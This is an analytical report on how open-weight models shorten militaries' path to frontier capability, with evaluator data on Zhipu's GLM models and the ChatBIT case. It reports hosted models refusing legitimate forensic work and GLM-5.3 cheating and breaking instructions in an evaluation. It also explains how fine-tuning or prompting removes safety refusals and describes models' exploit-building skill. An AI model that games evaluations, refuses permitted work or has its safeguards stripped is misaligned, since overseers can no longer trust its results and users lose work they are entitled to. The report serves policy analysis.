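# Open-weight AI models and how quickly militaries reach frontier capability

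## What open weights are and the delays they can remove

An open-weight AI model is one whose developer has published its trained parameters, so that anyone can download, run and modify it. Outsiders can use a closed model, such as OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini, only through its developer's service or under contract. Meta and the French company Mistral AI have published the parameters of large language models since 2023, and Chinese companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot have done the same. Since 2025 the strongest open-weight models have come from Chinese laboratories, according to *The best AI you can own is Chinese*, a July 2026 analysis by the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank.

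Armed forces want language models to summarise reports, write code, sort intelligence and, increasingly, help choose targets. They usually acquire technology slowly, through tenders, security checks and contracts. An open-weight model can be downloaded from a public website, which may remove much of the usual delay, as readily for a hostile army or an armed group as for a friendly army. How much time this saves depends on which delay is considered.

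### What the file contains

A language model consists of a program and a very long list of numbers, called parameters or weights, which the program combines with the user's text to produce a reply. Developers set the weights by training the model. They run examples through it, trillions of fragments of text for a large model, and adjust the weights until the outputs meet their objective. The NTIA, the US Commerce Department agency that reported on open models in 2024, describes the weights as what the model has learned. The weights are stored as a file, which people can copy like any other.

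The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own servers. Users send in text through a website or an API (an application programming interface, which lets one piece of software send requests to another) and get text back. Once a developer publishes the weights, users can do several things that are impossible or restricted with a closed model.

People who download open weights can run the model on their own computers without connecting to the developer. This protects private records at a hospital or bank, and it may be the main attraction for an intelligence staff, which can use the model without sending secret material outside. They can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller set of data to suit a particular task. An army might fine-tune a general model on its own field manuals and message formats. The NTIA notes that such customisation takes far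 less knowledge, money and computing power than training a model from scratch. Users can also shrink a model by storing its weights as less precise numbers (quantization) or by deleting some of them (pruning), and neither technique requires new data.

Fine-tuning can also remove a model's refusals. Developers train their models to refuse certain requests, such as for help building weapons, but anyone who has the weights can train that behaviour away and share the altered copy. People also get around closed models' safeguards with carefully worded prompts, and researchers have removed safeguards using the fine-tuning that some developers sell through their APIs. A closed model's developer can still watch for abuse and cut off accounts, but nobody can withdraw published weights. Mistral, for example, released one of its models through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system that no single party controls.

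Distillation is a different technique, in which one model is trained on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. It requires only those outputs, so a competitor can distil a closed model without access to its weights. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* gives fear of distillation as one reason the leading American laboratories do not publish even their older models.

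A military that downloads an open-weight model still has to supply the computers and staff to run it. The largest models need far more computing power than a laptop has, and staff are scarce even in the richest military. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that the Pentagon has too few machine-learning engineers, and that a new engineer waits most of a year for a security clearance before starting meaningful work. The download also rarely includes the training data, so the military usually cannot rebuild the model or check what went into it. The vendor of a closed model can update it for its customers, but a military using a downloaded model has to fetch each newer version, repeat the fine-tuning and test the result itself.

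Journalists and officials often call all these models "open-source", which is a stricter term. Under the Open Source Initiative's definition, anyone must be free to use, study, modify and share an open-source AI system for any purpose without asking permission. The developer must also publish the code and enough detail about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Meta's Llama models fail on both counts. Meyer (2024) explained in *Meta’s military push is as much about the battle for open-source AI* that Meta does not disclose the training data and restricts how people may use the models. At the time, the licence's acceptable use policy, which lists the uses the developer forbids, ruled out military applications. The distinction matters less for the speed of military access than it does to programmers, because an army can work from the weights alone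 and can obtain them even if it ignores the licence.

### Three delays

People who argue about how fast open models reach militaries are often measuring different things.

The release gap is the time between a closed model reaching a level of capability and an open-weight model matching it. It depends on developers, so a military cannot shorten it by working faster. The NTIA, a US government agency, recommends that officials assess this gap, according to the Benton Institute's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*. Estimates of its length vary with the test and the date, and they tend to start from public releases. In this report, the frontier means the most capable models in existence at a given date, including those not yet released, so the best downloadable models are further behind it than comparisons of released models suggest.

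The uptake lag is the time between the release of an open-weight model and its first documented military use or purchase request. The measured lag can be too long, because secret use may come earlier than anything on the public record. It can also be shorter than the lag to real use if it ends with a procurement notice, which is a public body's published request to buy something. A notice shows intent to buy, but the body may never use what it asked for.

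The fielding lag is the time between first military use and routine use by units. Large organisations lose years at this stage. *Is the Pentagon Slowing Artificial Intelligence Adoption?* (Plumb and Horowitz, 2025) cites the Pentagon's Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control programme, which supplies command centres with software for handling operational data, as an example of things going well. The programme took eighteen months to reach a minimum working capability and another six to deploy globally. Plumb and Horowitz, who had both held senior Pentagon posts, Radha Plumb as head of its AI office, wrote that large organisations more often have impressive pilots that "refuse to scale".

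### What a download replaces

This report examines the claim that open release sharply shortens a military's lag in reaching frontier capability, because downloading a model replaces the purchase, the security approval and the vendor's consent. The claim is stronger for some of these steps than for others.

Open weights most clearly remove the delay of purchasing. The weights usually cost nothing, and a researcher at a military academy can download them the same day. The computers to run them still cost money, but an army may already own enough for a trial.

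Open weights also remove the need for the vendor's consent, and recent events suggest that this matters a lot. According to the Atlantic Council's *Why banning open-source AI is a bad idea*, the AI company Hugging Face was investigating a break-in to its own systems in July 2026 when the hosted models it tried blocked the forensic work, so it continued with a Chinese open-weight model on its own machines. Militaries have the same problem on a larger scale. When Anthropic insisted on limits to the use of Claude for fully autonomous warfare and domestic surveillance, the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk. In June President Trump signed a memorandum that bars vendors from disabling systems on which warfighters depend, according to The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster*. The rule shows that the government is worried about depending on vendors' consent, and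 it would not need the rule for models whose weights were on its own servers.

Open-weight models still need security approval. In the American system, an authority to operate certifies that a program is safe enough to run on a government network. Kane and Chaudhry put the time for a single authorisation at twelve to eighteen months, and they cite a mid-2026 survey of Pentagon decision-makers in which nobody reported a timeline under six months. Because the check protects the network that hosts the software, it applies to free programs as much as to paid ones, and a model of foreign origin may well get more scrutiny. However, an officer can download the model and run it on a machine that isn't connected to anything important, and so start work before anyone has approved it for the systems that matter. That shortens the uptake lag a great deal but may do nothing for the fielding lag.

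A military could waive its checks. In a study of what slows AI adoption in the US armed forces, the Carnegie Endowment (2026) warns that gutting testing capacity could endanger soldiers' lives and could itself discourage adoption, partly because soldiers are unlikely to rely on tools that nobody has shown to work. Forces with less to lose from a bad tool, or less concern for who gets hurt, may weigh these risks differently.

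### An invented timeline

The following example is invented, though its twelve months for security authorisation is the low end of the American range above. A company releases a closed model in month 0. Six months later, another developer publishes an open-weight model that matches it. One military waits for the open-weight model and begins using it four weeks after publication, on computers cut off from its operational network. Another spends three months contracting for the closed model and waits for authorisation before using it. Each needs twelve months to get authorisation for its operational network, then six months to connect the model to its records and train its units.

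| Step | Military that downloads | Military that contracts |
|---|---|---|
| Release of the closed model | Month 0 | Month 0 |
| Signature of a contract | None needed | Month 3 |
| Publication of the matching open-weight model | Month 6 | Irrelevant |
| First use | Month 7 | Month 15 |
| Authorisation for the operational network | Month 19 | Month 15 |
| Routine use in units | Month 25 | Month 21 |

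The downloading military had an uptake lag of four weeks, so it did use the model "within weeks" of release. The release gap was six months, and the fielding lag was eighteen months. The downloading military finished four months after its rival, despite starting eight months earlier.

The order of finish deserves little weight because I chose these numbers, and different ones could easily change it. If the release gap shrinks from six months to two, the downloader reaches routine use in month 21 and the two militaries tie. Skipping authorisation altogether helps the downloader more, bringing it to routine use in month 13, eight months ahead of the other military.

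Changing the contractor's assumptions matters just as much. Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), a law firm's briefing for defence contractors, describes the Pentagon's January 2026 goal of having vendors' latest models in use within 30 days of public release. A military that met this target on a network where the vendor already had authorisation would be using the closed model in month 1 and could have it in routine use by month 7, when the downloader is only starting. The survey evidence makes it doubtful that the Pentagon can keep to 30 days, and it missed its own July deadline for first demonstrations of its priority AI projects. Still, an open release would not clearly be faster for a rich military with willing vendors. The right-hand column does not apply to a military to which no vendor will sell, so the open model is its only route,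 even if that takes until month 25.

### Money and organisation

*The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), by Michael Horowitz, a political scientist and co-author of the Pentagon article above, addresses why some militaries profit from a new technology and others do not. His adoption-capacity theory holds that the spread of a military innovation, once others know about it, depends on the money needed to buy or build it and the organisational change needed to use it, in recruiting, training or operations. Nuclear weapons, as Albert Chavez's review of the book summarises them, require enormous sums but comparatively little reorganisation. Aircraft carriers require a great deal of both, and most navies have preferred to counter them with submarines and missiles. Suicide bombing costs little but requires a group to change how it works, which Horowitz argues is why older and successful organisations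 such as the Provisional IRA did not adopt it and al-Qaeda did.

A free download makes a model cheaper to obtain but does not help a military reorganize to use it, so we can't tell from that alone who gains. Horowitz's *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018) gives two reasons to expect AI to spread quickly: commercial technology spreads faster than purely military technology, and running a trained algorithm takes far less computing power than training it. It also gives reason to expect little from access by itself. Every country in mid-nineteenth-century Europe had railways, rifles and the telegraph at about the same time, but the Prussian army was the first to work out how to combine them.

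How much open weights speed up adoption depends on what militaries want the models for. Horowitz points out that software for sorting drone footage threatens nobody's career and fits into the work analysts already do, whereas systems that change how a force plans and fights meet resistance from officers whose status rests on the old way. If militaries mostly want models for the first kind of work, the main obstacles were money and permission, and a free download removes much of both. If they want the second kind, every army can download the same model, and the advantage goes to whichever one can reorganise around it.

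It is hard to predict which one that will be, because an organisation's flexibility is hard to measure before it has been tried. Horowitz used a militant group's age as his measure, and critics writing for H-Diplo/ISSF, a forum for scholars of international security, replied that size was the better one. An old, small group would be expected to be slow to use a free model if judged by its age, but quick if judged by its size.

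## How far open models trail closed ones: Zhipu's GLM models in 2026

In the invented timeline, an open-weight model matches a closed one after six months. Several evaluators measured how long this actually took during 2026, and much of their work concerns the Chinese company Zhipu AI, which operates as Z.ai outside China. Researchers from Tsinghua University founded Zhipu in Beijing in 2019. It published the weights of its language model GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026 and announced the next version, GLM-5.3, on 14 August.

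### From a score to a number of months

*How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026), a programmer's personal project, uses a simple rule to measure the release gap. An open-weight model's gap is the time between its release and the earliest date on which any closed model scored at least as high on the same test. GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the Intelligence Index, which the firm Artificial Analysis compiles from several hard tests. That put it 3.4 months behind GPT-5.4, the first closed model to reach that level.

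That number is the time since closed models passed GLM-5.2's level. It is a poor guide to the remaining gap in scores, because the best closed model on the index in June, Claude Fable 5, already scored 60.

The rule can also turn a trivial difference in score into a large difference in months. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into its Capabilities Index. Zhipu's GLM-5.1, released in April 2026, scored 149.94 on the index. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored 150.00, so the rule gives a gap of eight months. With one tenth of a point more, GLM-5.1 would have passed GPT-5 and been matched with a later closed model, perhaps one as late as Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025. Epoch's margin of error for GLM-5.1 runs from about 148 to 157. A gap based on one model and one test is therefore somewhat unreliable, and careful evaluators pool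 tests or average over several releases.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government body that tests AI models, downloaded GLM-5.2, ran it on rented servers, and reproduced two of Zhipu's published scores to check that it was set up properly. CAISI then pooled its test results using item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing that estimates a model's ability from the tasks it solves and how hard those tasks are. A model that scores 400 points higher on the resulting scale has ten times the odds of solving a task. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) judged the model's overall ability similar to that of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025, and its cyber ability similar to that of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026. GLM-5.2 therefore trailed by about six months overall and a little over four months on cyber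 tasks. A military that downloaded it on the day of its release would have received, without having to buy the model, roughly the general ability that OpenAI's customers had been using since December.

CAISI's separate scores, all percentages, vary much more than its summary suggests.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics competition (OTIS-AIME 2025) | 98.6 | 100.0 | 99.5 |
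| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 91.4 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| Repairing real software (SWE-Bench Verified) | 75.3 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench) | 41.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| Building exploits for known flaws (ExploitBench) | 21.4 | 40.7 | 57.2 |

All three models score near the maximum on the mathematics and science questions, so these tests barely distinguish them. The large differences are on longer practical tasks. PortBench is also a private test written by CAISI, so no developer could have trained on its answers. Zhipu had placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in coding ability, but on PortBench CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6.

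### Cyber tasks

Government evaluators have tested cyber skill more thoroughly than any other capability an armed force would want from a model. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tracked it since 2023 and published its first comparison of open and closed models, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, in July 2026. It put the gap at 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months in AISI's unpublished tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

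The first of AISI's two kinds of test was a set of 70 short tasks in fields such as cryptography and reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code). A technically minded novice could do the easiest 18, while the hardest 8 normally need a decade of experience. Each model had five attempts at every task. GLM-5.2 performed about as well at every level of difficulty as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were released four months before it. V4-Pro, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

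The second kind was the cyber range, a simulated network in which a model has to carry out a many-step attack without help. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a company network of about 20 machines and has 32 steps, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was just under seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been the strongest closed model on cyber tasks. On this range, V4-Pro must therefore trail closed models by more than seven months, the upper end of AISI's headline figure.

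AISI considers the ranges weaker evidence than the short tasks because there are fewer ranges. It also can't tell whether a model that stalls lacks cyber skill or just can't keep track of a long task. The simulated networks have no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, which makes every model look more capable than it is. But AISI made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open models, and thinks it slightly underrated them.

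The open models were also cheaper. At advertised prices, one full run on a range cost about $85 with either Claude model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. An armed group with little money may be better off with a seven-month-old model at a seventieth of the price.

Both institutes switched off the outer layer of safeguards on the closed models to measure their full capabilities. Ordinary customers get versions with those safeguards on, which may refuse such work. For someone the developer hasn't trusted with fuller access, the open model may be closer to the best available tool than a gap of four to seven months implies.

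In July, UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3. The Chinese company Moonshot AI had just released the model and planned to publish its weights by the end of the month. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) put it ahead of GLM-5.2 and well behind the best American models. On ExploitBench, Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 24%. On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest closed models. It finished the whole range in one attempt out of ten, while the best two closed models finished it in six and seven.

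The institutes did not estimate in months how far Kimi K3 trailed, and its overall cyber rating rested on a single benchmark. In their ExploitBench results, the strongest closed models gained full control of the targeted program, the most serious outcome, on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws, while Kimi K3 did so on none. So in July the open models were making progress on the early stages of exploit work but could not complete it.

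### Did GLM-5.3 match Mythos Preview?

GLM-5.3 could complete it. Zhipu held back the weights when it announced the model because it considered GLM-5.3 very good at finding and exploiting security flaws, and wanted two weeks to test and strengthen the safety controls. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reported that selected security partners had access in the meantime, and that Zhipu acknowledged it would have no control over the model once the weights were public. The delay counts towards the release gap because nobody could download GLM-5.3 on 14 August, but it adds little to a gap of several months.

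Zhipu made GLM-5.3 by keeping the base model of GLM-5.2 and extending post-training, the later stage in which developers teach a model particular skills. "Scaling post-training is all we did for GLM-5.3", Zhipu wrote in its announcement, quoted in noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026). The new training included practice at finding vulnerabilities in simulated environments. In Zhipu's own tests, the score on ExploitBench rose from 24.4% to 54.4%, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the teaching company DeepLearning.AI. Zhipu had meant to improve the model's ability to find flaws, and the article describes the gain in exploiting them as a side effect. The improvement came two months after GLM-5.2.

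In a joint report on Chinese open-weight models, the US House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party wrote that GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits "at a level comparable to Mythos Preview", an American model considered too dangerous for general release "just five months earlier". The committees cited an unnamed American developer, evidently Anthropic, which makes Mythos Preview. Anthropic researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that GLM-5.3 had similarly strong abilities.

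Anthropic's numbers support this limited statement. Kumari (2026) reports in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* that GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench (12%) and Mythos Preview in 56 (14%). A difference of six successes could easily be chance. In Anthropic's own private test, GLM-5.3 succeeded on 4% of 100 tasks, while GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 succeeded on none. Anthropic competes with Zhipu and has an interest in showing that its own restricted release was the responsible course. But Zhipu's own ExploitBench score for GLM-5.3, 54.4%, is also close to the 57.2% that CAISI measured for Mythos Preview in July. The comparison is rough because the scores come from different testers, whose results for GLM-5.2 differed by three points.

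The interval is also about right. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, and Zhipu's weights were due at the end of August, between four and five months later.

The statement does not hold for cyber skill in general. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an October 2026 analysis for Epoch AI, Barry found that GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model on an index of many cyber tests, at the level closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. Counting back from August, closed models reached that level in January or February, before Mythos Preview. CAISI published its own assessment of GLM-5.3 on 17 September and, according to Fasano and colleagues, called it the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far. That ranking covers only open models, so it does not show that GLM-5.3 matches closed ones.

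Closed models had also improved by August. In Zhipu's tests, Claude Mythos 5 scored 78.0% on ExploitBench and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 76.5%. The committees concluded that Chinese models are no longer safely six months behind in critical areas, especially cybersecurity. That seems right for building exploits, but the newest estimate of the gap for cyber work as a whole is still six to seven months.

### Why the general and cyber gaps differ

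Epoch AI's index is the usual reference for general AI ability. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the leading open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of three months, or about 7 points. In May 2026, it estimated that the gap since January had been four months, or 8 points, which is about the distance between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes this as a slight widening, but the gap may not have widened. The new figure has a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 11 points, according to Tech Jacks Solutions' *Epoch AI Quantifies the Open vs. Closed AI Gap*, and the old figure is at the lower edge of that range.

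Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists two gaps that Epoch has since published for narrower skills. One is the cyber estimate above. In the other, from September, open models trailed by about seven months on a test of visual and spatial reasoning that uses photographs of half-assembled IKEA furniture.

| Evaluator | Open-weight models | Skill | Release gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Leading models to October 2025 | General | 3 months |
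| Epoch AI | Leading models, January to May 2026 | General | 4 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | General | 6 months |
| AISI | Models of January to September 2025 | Cyber | 6 to 10 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Cyber | 4 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | Cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | Leading models, September 2026 | Visual reasoning | 7 months |

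CAISI found a shorter gap on cyber tasks than in general, and Epoch found the reverse. Differences between the tests explain part of the disagreement. General indexes rely on question sets on which the best models already score close to the maximum, while CAISI's general rating includes its private programming test, on which GLM-5.2 did badly. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compared public benchmarks with private ones and found that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. The analysis comes from people who run a private benchmark, and it cautions that its data are imperfect. People who test open models privately often rent them from outside hosts, and a host that serves a degraded copy would make the gap look larger than it is.

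Timing probably explains more. AISI recorded some of its largest jumps in cyber ability in April 2026, with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. If an open model then improves a great deal but still scores slightly below them, its closest match is a closed model from before the jump. Its gap in months therefore grows even while its scores rise, which may be what happened to GLM-5.3 on Epoch's index.

Developers also choose what to train for. GLM-5.3 more than doubled its predecessor's ExploitBench score but scored 91.7% on the graduate science questions, barely above the 91.4% that CAISI had measured for GLM-5.2. Zhipu's rivals also accuse Chinese laboratories of distilling American models, which would help most with the skills shown in the copied outputs. A military should therefore expect a shorter gap in fields that a commercial developer has targeted than in other fields.

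The gap differs by task, though public debate often treats it as a single number that is about to vanish. The policy researcher Zilan Qian points out that general benchmarks have consistently placed Chinese models months behind over the past year, and that people who believe China is catching up tend to cite other things, such as its electricity supply or its pool of engineers. The general figures support her. The results on exploit building are less reassuring, because two months of extra training closed most of the gap with a model from April.

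### What the months leave out

Every figure in the table starts from a closed model that outsiders knew about. Laboratories use their models internally before they announce them, and they never put some of them on general sale. Anthropic, for example, gave Mythos Preview only to selected partners, who used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. An estimate limited to models on general sale would omit it. The published gaps therefore understate the distance to the frontier by an unknown amount, and a government with early access to a laboratory's work is that much further ahead of an army that relies on downloaded models.

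The gaps also apply only to users who can run the strongest open model. GLM-5.3 has 753 billion parameters, and CAISI needed data-centre chips to run its predecessor at the speed and precision of Zhipu's own service. In August 2025 Epoch estimated that models small enough for consumer hardware trail the frontier by a year or less. That lag is more relevant to a militia or a single battalion, and it may be three times as long as the lag for a well-equipped general staff.

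High benchmark scores can overstate what a model does in practice. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the security company Irregular found GLM-5.3 could succeed at multistage attacks, but that it violated its instructions in a separate evaluation. A correct answer reached by cheating is weak evidence that the model could have solved the problem as set. GLM-5.3 does have real offensive skill, however. Epoch AI reported at the end of October that it had produced working exploits for six releases of the Firefox browser from newly published security fixes, at roughly $1,000 each.

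These tests measure programming, mathematics, science questions and attacks on computers, so they cover no military work outside cyberspace. AISI warns that its cyber results allow no conclusions about other abilities, and a gap on school mathematics may likewise differ from the gap on intelligence analysis. No public benchmark seems to have tested both open and closed models on summarising field reports, translating intercepted radio traffic, planning supply routes or picking out vehicles in drone footage. On the clerical tasks, a model six months behind may be as good as the newest one, because even older models do them adequately. For footage, the nearest evidence is the seven-month gap in visual reasoning, but that was measured on photographs of furniture. An army that wants a better answer would have to build a test from its own material, and would have little reason to publish the result.

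## ChatBIT and other Chinese military research on American models

The best-known early case of a military taking up an open-weight model involved a much weaker model than GLM-5.3. On 1 November 2024, the Reuters story *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use on back of Meta's Llama* (Pomfret and Pang, 2024) reported that researchers linked to the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, had turned Llama into a military question-answering tool called ChatBIT. The story drew on academic papers and on Sunny Cheung of the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank that studies China. Cheung called ChatBIT the first substantial evidence that PLA experts had been systematically trying to use open language models. He published his own analysis, *PRC Adapts Meta's Llama for Military and Security AI Applications* (Cheung, 2024), the same day.

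### What the researchers built

ChatBIT was meant for open-source intelligence, which analysts gather from public sources such as news sites and technical journals. (The term is unrelated to open-source software.) In *Large language model-driven open-source intelligence cognition*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) complained that existing language models state falsehoods too often for analysts to rely on them. They fine-tuned a 13-billion-parameter version of Llama on about 100,000 dialogue records on military subjects that they had collected from the internet.

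Three of the six authors worked at the Beijing Institute of Technology and one at Minzu University. The other two, Geng Guotong and Li Weiwei, worked at separate institutes of the Academy of Military Science, the PLA's leading research body. The journal, *National Defense Technology*, belongs to the PLA's National University of Defense Technology. The only funder listed is the civilian Beijing Natural Science Foundation, so the paper looks more like a university project with military co-authors than a weapons programme.

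The work was probably cheap. Cheung cites the paper when he describes LoRA, a form of fine-tuning in which developers leave the original weights unchanged and train a much smaller set of added numbers that adjusts the model's answers. LMSYS, a group of university researchers, fine-tuned a Llama model of the same size for about $300 in March 2023, according to its *Vicuna* (2023).

Joelle Pineau, a vice president of AI research at Meta, told Reuters that 100,000 records were "a drop in the ocean" compared with the trillions of tokens (fragments of text) that developers use to train most models. But those trillions are for pre-training, and the records were for fine-tuning, which normally takes little data. LMSYS used only about 70,000 conversations. Pineau was still right to doubt how much the researchers had achieved, though Meta had an interest in playing the case down. Fine-tuning on 100,000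 records can teach a model military vocabulary, some facts and a style of answering, but it is unlikely to improve the model's general capability much.

According to Pomfret and Pang, the researchers wanted ChatBIT to gather and process intelligence and to give reliable information for operational decisions. The researchers also planned to explore its use in strategic planning, simulation training and command decision-making. The reported tests covered only questions and answers.

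### Llama or Llama 2

The sources disagree about which model the team started from. Meta released the first Llama in February 2023 and its successor in July 2023, and both came in a 13-billion-parameter size. *Llama 2* (2023) reports that the second was trained on 40 per cent more data and can take in twice as much text at once.

Reuters first wrote that the researchers had used "Llama 2 13B", released in February 2023, but the model Meta released that month was the original Llama. The Taipei Times copy of the story has "an earlier Llama 2 13B", and the Pakistan Today copy has "an earlier Llama 13B". Cheung wrote that the 13B model was based on Llama 2, but he traced it to Meta's February 2023 paper. A July 2025 commentary from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, still made the mistake of naming Llama 2 (RSIS, 2025).

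ChatBIT's base model was almost certainly the first Llama. In their abstract, Zhang and colleagues call it "LLaMA-13B", without a 2 and with the capitalization Meta used for the first model. They also compared ChatBIT with Vicuna-13B, which LMSYS originally built from the first Llama. The researchers may have written the name imprecisely.

Reuters dates the paper to June 2024, which puts the uptake lag at 16 months from the first Llama. If the base had been Llama 2, the lag would have been 11 months. Cheung dates the paper to March 2024, apparently because he read the journal's issue number, 3, as a month. Even with that date, the lag would be 13 months from the first Llama, or eight from Llama 2.

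None of these figures is close to "within weeks", but they measure the time to publication. The researchers must have had the model working earlier, though how much earlier is unknown, since they still had to test it, write the paper and get it through the journal. LMSYS published Vicuna about a month after Meta released Llama, so people who already know how can do the technical work in weeks. Downloading the model was probably not what delayed the Chinese paper.

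The model was also old by the time the paper appeared. Llama 2 had been available for almost a year, and a month after the paper Meta released Llama 3.1, which it said rivalled the best closed models. Cheung notes that the first Llama 13B beat GPT-3 on various benchmarks. OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, so the military researchers were publishing work based on a model roughly comparable to closed models several years old. The release gap accounts for much of that delay and the uptake lag for the rest.

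Meta made a similar point to Reuters, calling the role of "a single, and outdated, version" of an American model irrelevant when China was investing more than a trillion dollars in AI. That is a fair reply to alarm about ChatBIT, but a weaker defence of releasing models in general, because a team that can fine-tune an old model can do the same with a newer one as soon as its weights are public.

### Where the 90 per cent came from

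Many people read that ChatBIT was 90 per cent as good as GPT-4, which would have been impressive for such a small model in 2024. Tom's Hardware, for example, attributed that claim to the researchers' own paper, but the abstract does not make it. The figure's meaning also seems to have changed each time someone repeated it.

The 90 per cent figure originated with Vicuna. In what it called a "fun and non-scientific evaluation", LMSYS asked GPT-4 to grade answers from several chatbots, and reported that Vicuna achieved more than 90 per cent of the quality of ChatGPT and Google's Bard. Cheung's analysis instead compared Vicuna with GPT-4, writing that it "allegedly" reached about 90 per cent of GPT-4's performance. Reuters then wrote that ChatBIT outperformed models roughly 90 per cent as capable as "ChatGPT-4", which is correct only if one accepts Cheung's version of the Vicuna result. Tom's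 Hardware later applied the figure to ChatBIT itself.

Zhang and colleagues measured something much narrower. They compared ChatBIT with Vicuna-13B on military questions, using two standard scores from research on translation and summarising. BLEU counts how many of the short word sequences in a model's answer also occur in a reference answer. ROUGE mostly does the reverse, counting how much of the reference answer appears in the model's answer. ROUGE-1 counts single words, ROUGE-2 counts pairs of words, and ROUGE-L uses the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both answers.

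| Score | ChatBIT's lead over Vicuna-13B |
|---|---|
| BLEU | 2.39 |
| ROUGE-1 | 3.21 |
| ROUGE-2 | 2.26 |
| ROUGE-L | 1.59 |

These scores usually run from 0 to 100, so the leads are small. The scores are also a poor measure of false answers, the problem the researchers set out to solve. If the reference answer is "The laboratory is in Maryland", a model that replies "The laboratory is in Montana" gets four of the five words right and scores 80 on ROUGE-1. A model that replies "Its site is Adelphi, near Washington" is correct but shares only the word "is", so it scores 20. Fine-tuning on military text would teach a model to word its answers like military text, which could raise all four scores without making the model more truthful.

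The paper does include two examples in which the answers differed in substance. Asked about the US Army Research Laboratory, ChatBIT described its work on AI, cybersecurity and drones, while Vicuna gave a wrong answer. Asked how a weapon's contribution to combat power relates to its combat effectiveness, ChatBIT gave a detailed analysis and Vicuna a superficial one. But the researchers chose these examples, and their 100,000 training records may well have contained the answers. The examples suggest that ChatBIT answered military questions better than a general chatbot of the same size from 2023, but the researchers never compared it with GPT-4.

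### What a research paper can prove

The paper shows that researchers at two PLA institutes helped to adapt an American model for military purposes, and that Meta's licence did not stop them. Molly Montgomery, Meta's director of public policy, told Reuters that any PLA use was "unauthorized and contrary to our acceptable use policy". But Meta had few means of enforcing the policy once the weights were public. (Days later it changed the policy to let American defence agencies use Llama.)

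It does not show that any military unit used ChatBIT. Pomfret and Pang found no statement on whether the model had gone into service, and neither the researchers nor China's defence ministry answered their questions. Cheung writes that the researchers considered ChatBIT ready for deployment, but researchers often say this about their own prototypes.

In the same issue of the journal, Liu and Yu (2024) of the Chengdu Aircraft Design Institute published *面向国防科技前沿的开源信息主题识别*, a paper on sorting public information about defence technology. They say in their abstract that their model "has been practically applied". So the journal's authors did report real use when they had some to report, and the ChatBIT abstract contains no such statement. Wu, Guo and Hou (2024), from the same Academy of Military Science institute as Geng, also had a paper in that issue, *The impact of multi-modal large language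 models on open-source audio-visual information research*. They judged that models that handle sound and images as well as text were still some way from direct application in their field.

This evidence does not rule out earlier secret use, so 16 months is an upper limit on the uptake lag. The fielding lag cannot be calculated because there is no sign that ChatBIT ever reached routine use.

### Other work on Llama

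Reuters and Jamestown found several more Chinese papers that used Llama. Two came from state-owned arms manufacturers. Researchers at the Aviation Industry Corporation of China (AVIC), which makes military aircraft, used Llama 2 to train a program that jams enemy radar in simulated air combat. Llama 2 set the overall jamming strategy, while a second program, trained by trial and error, adjusted the tactics from moment to moment. Cheung reports that the combination raised the reward score, the number the program is trained to maximise, by about 25 to 31 per cent. This gain was measured in simulation and may not carry over to a real radar.

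Researchers at an institute of NORINCO, which makes tanks and other weapons for the army, used the largest Llama 2 model, with 70 billion parameters, to direct simulated troops in training exercises. The model wrote behaviour scripts for the troops and helped them react to terrain and enemy movements.

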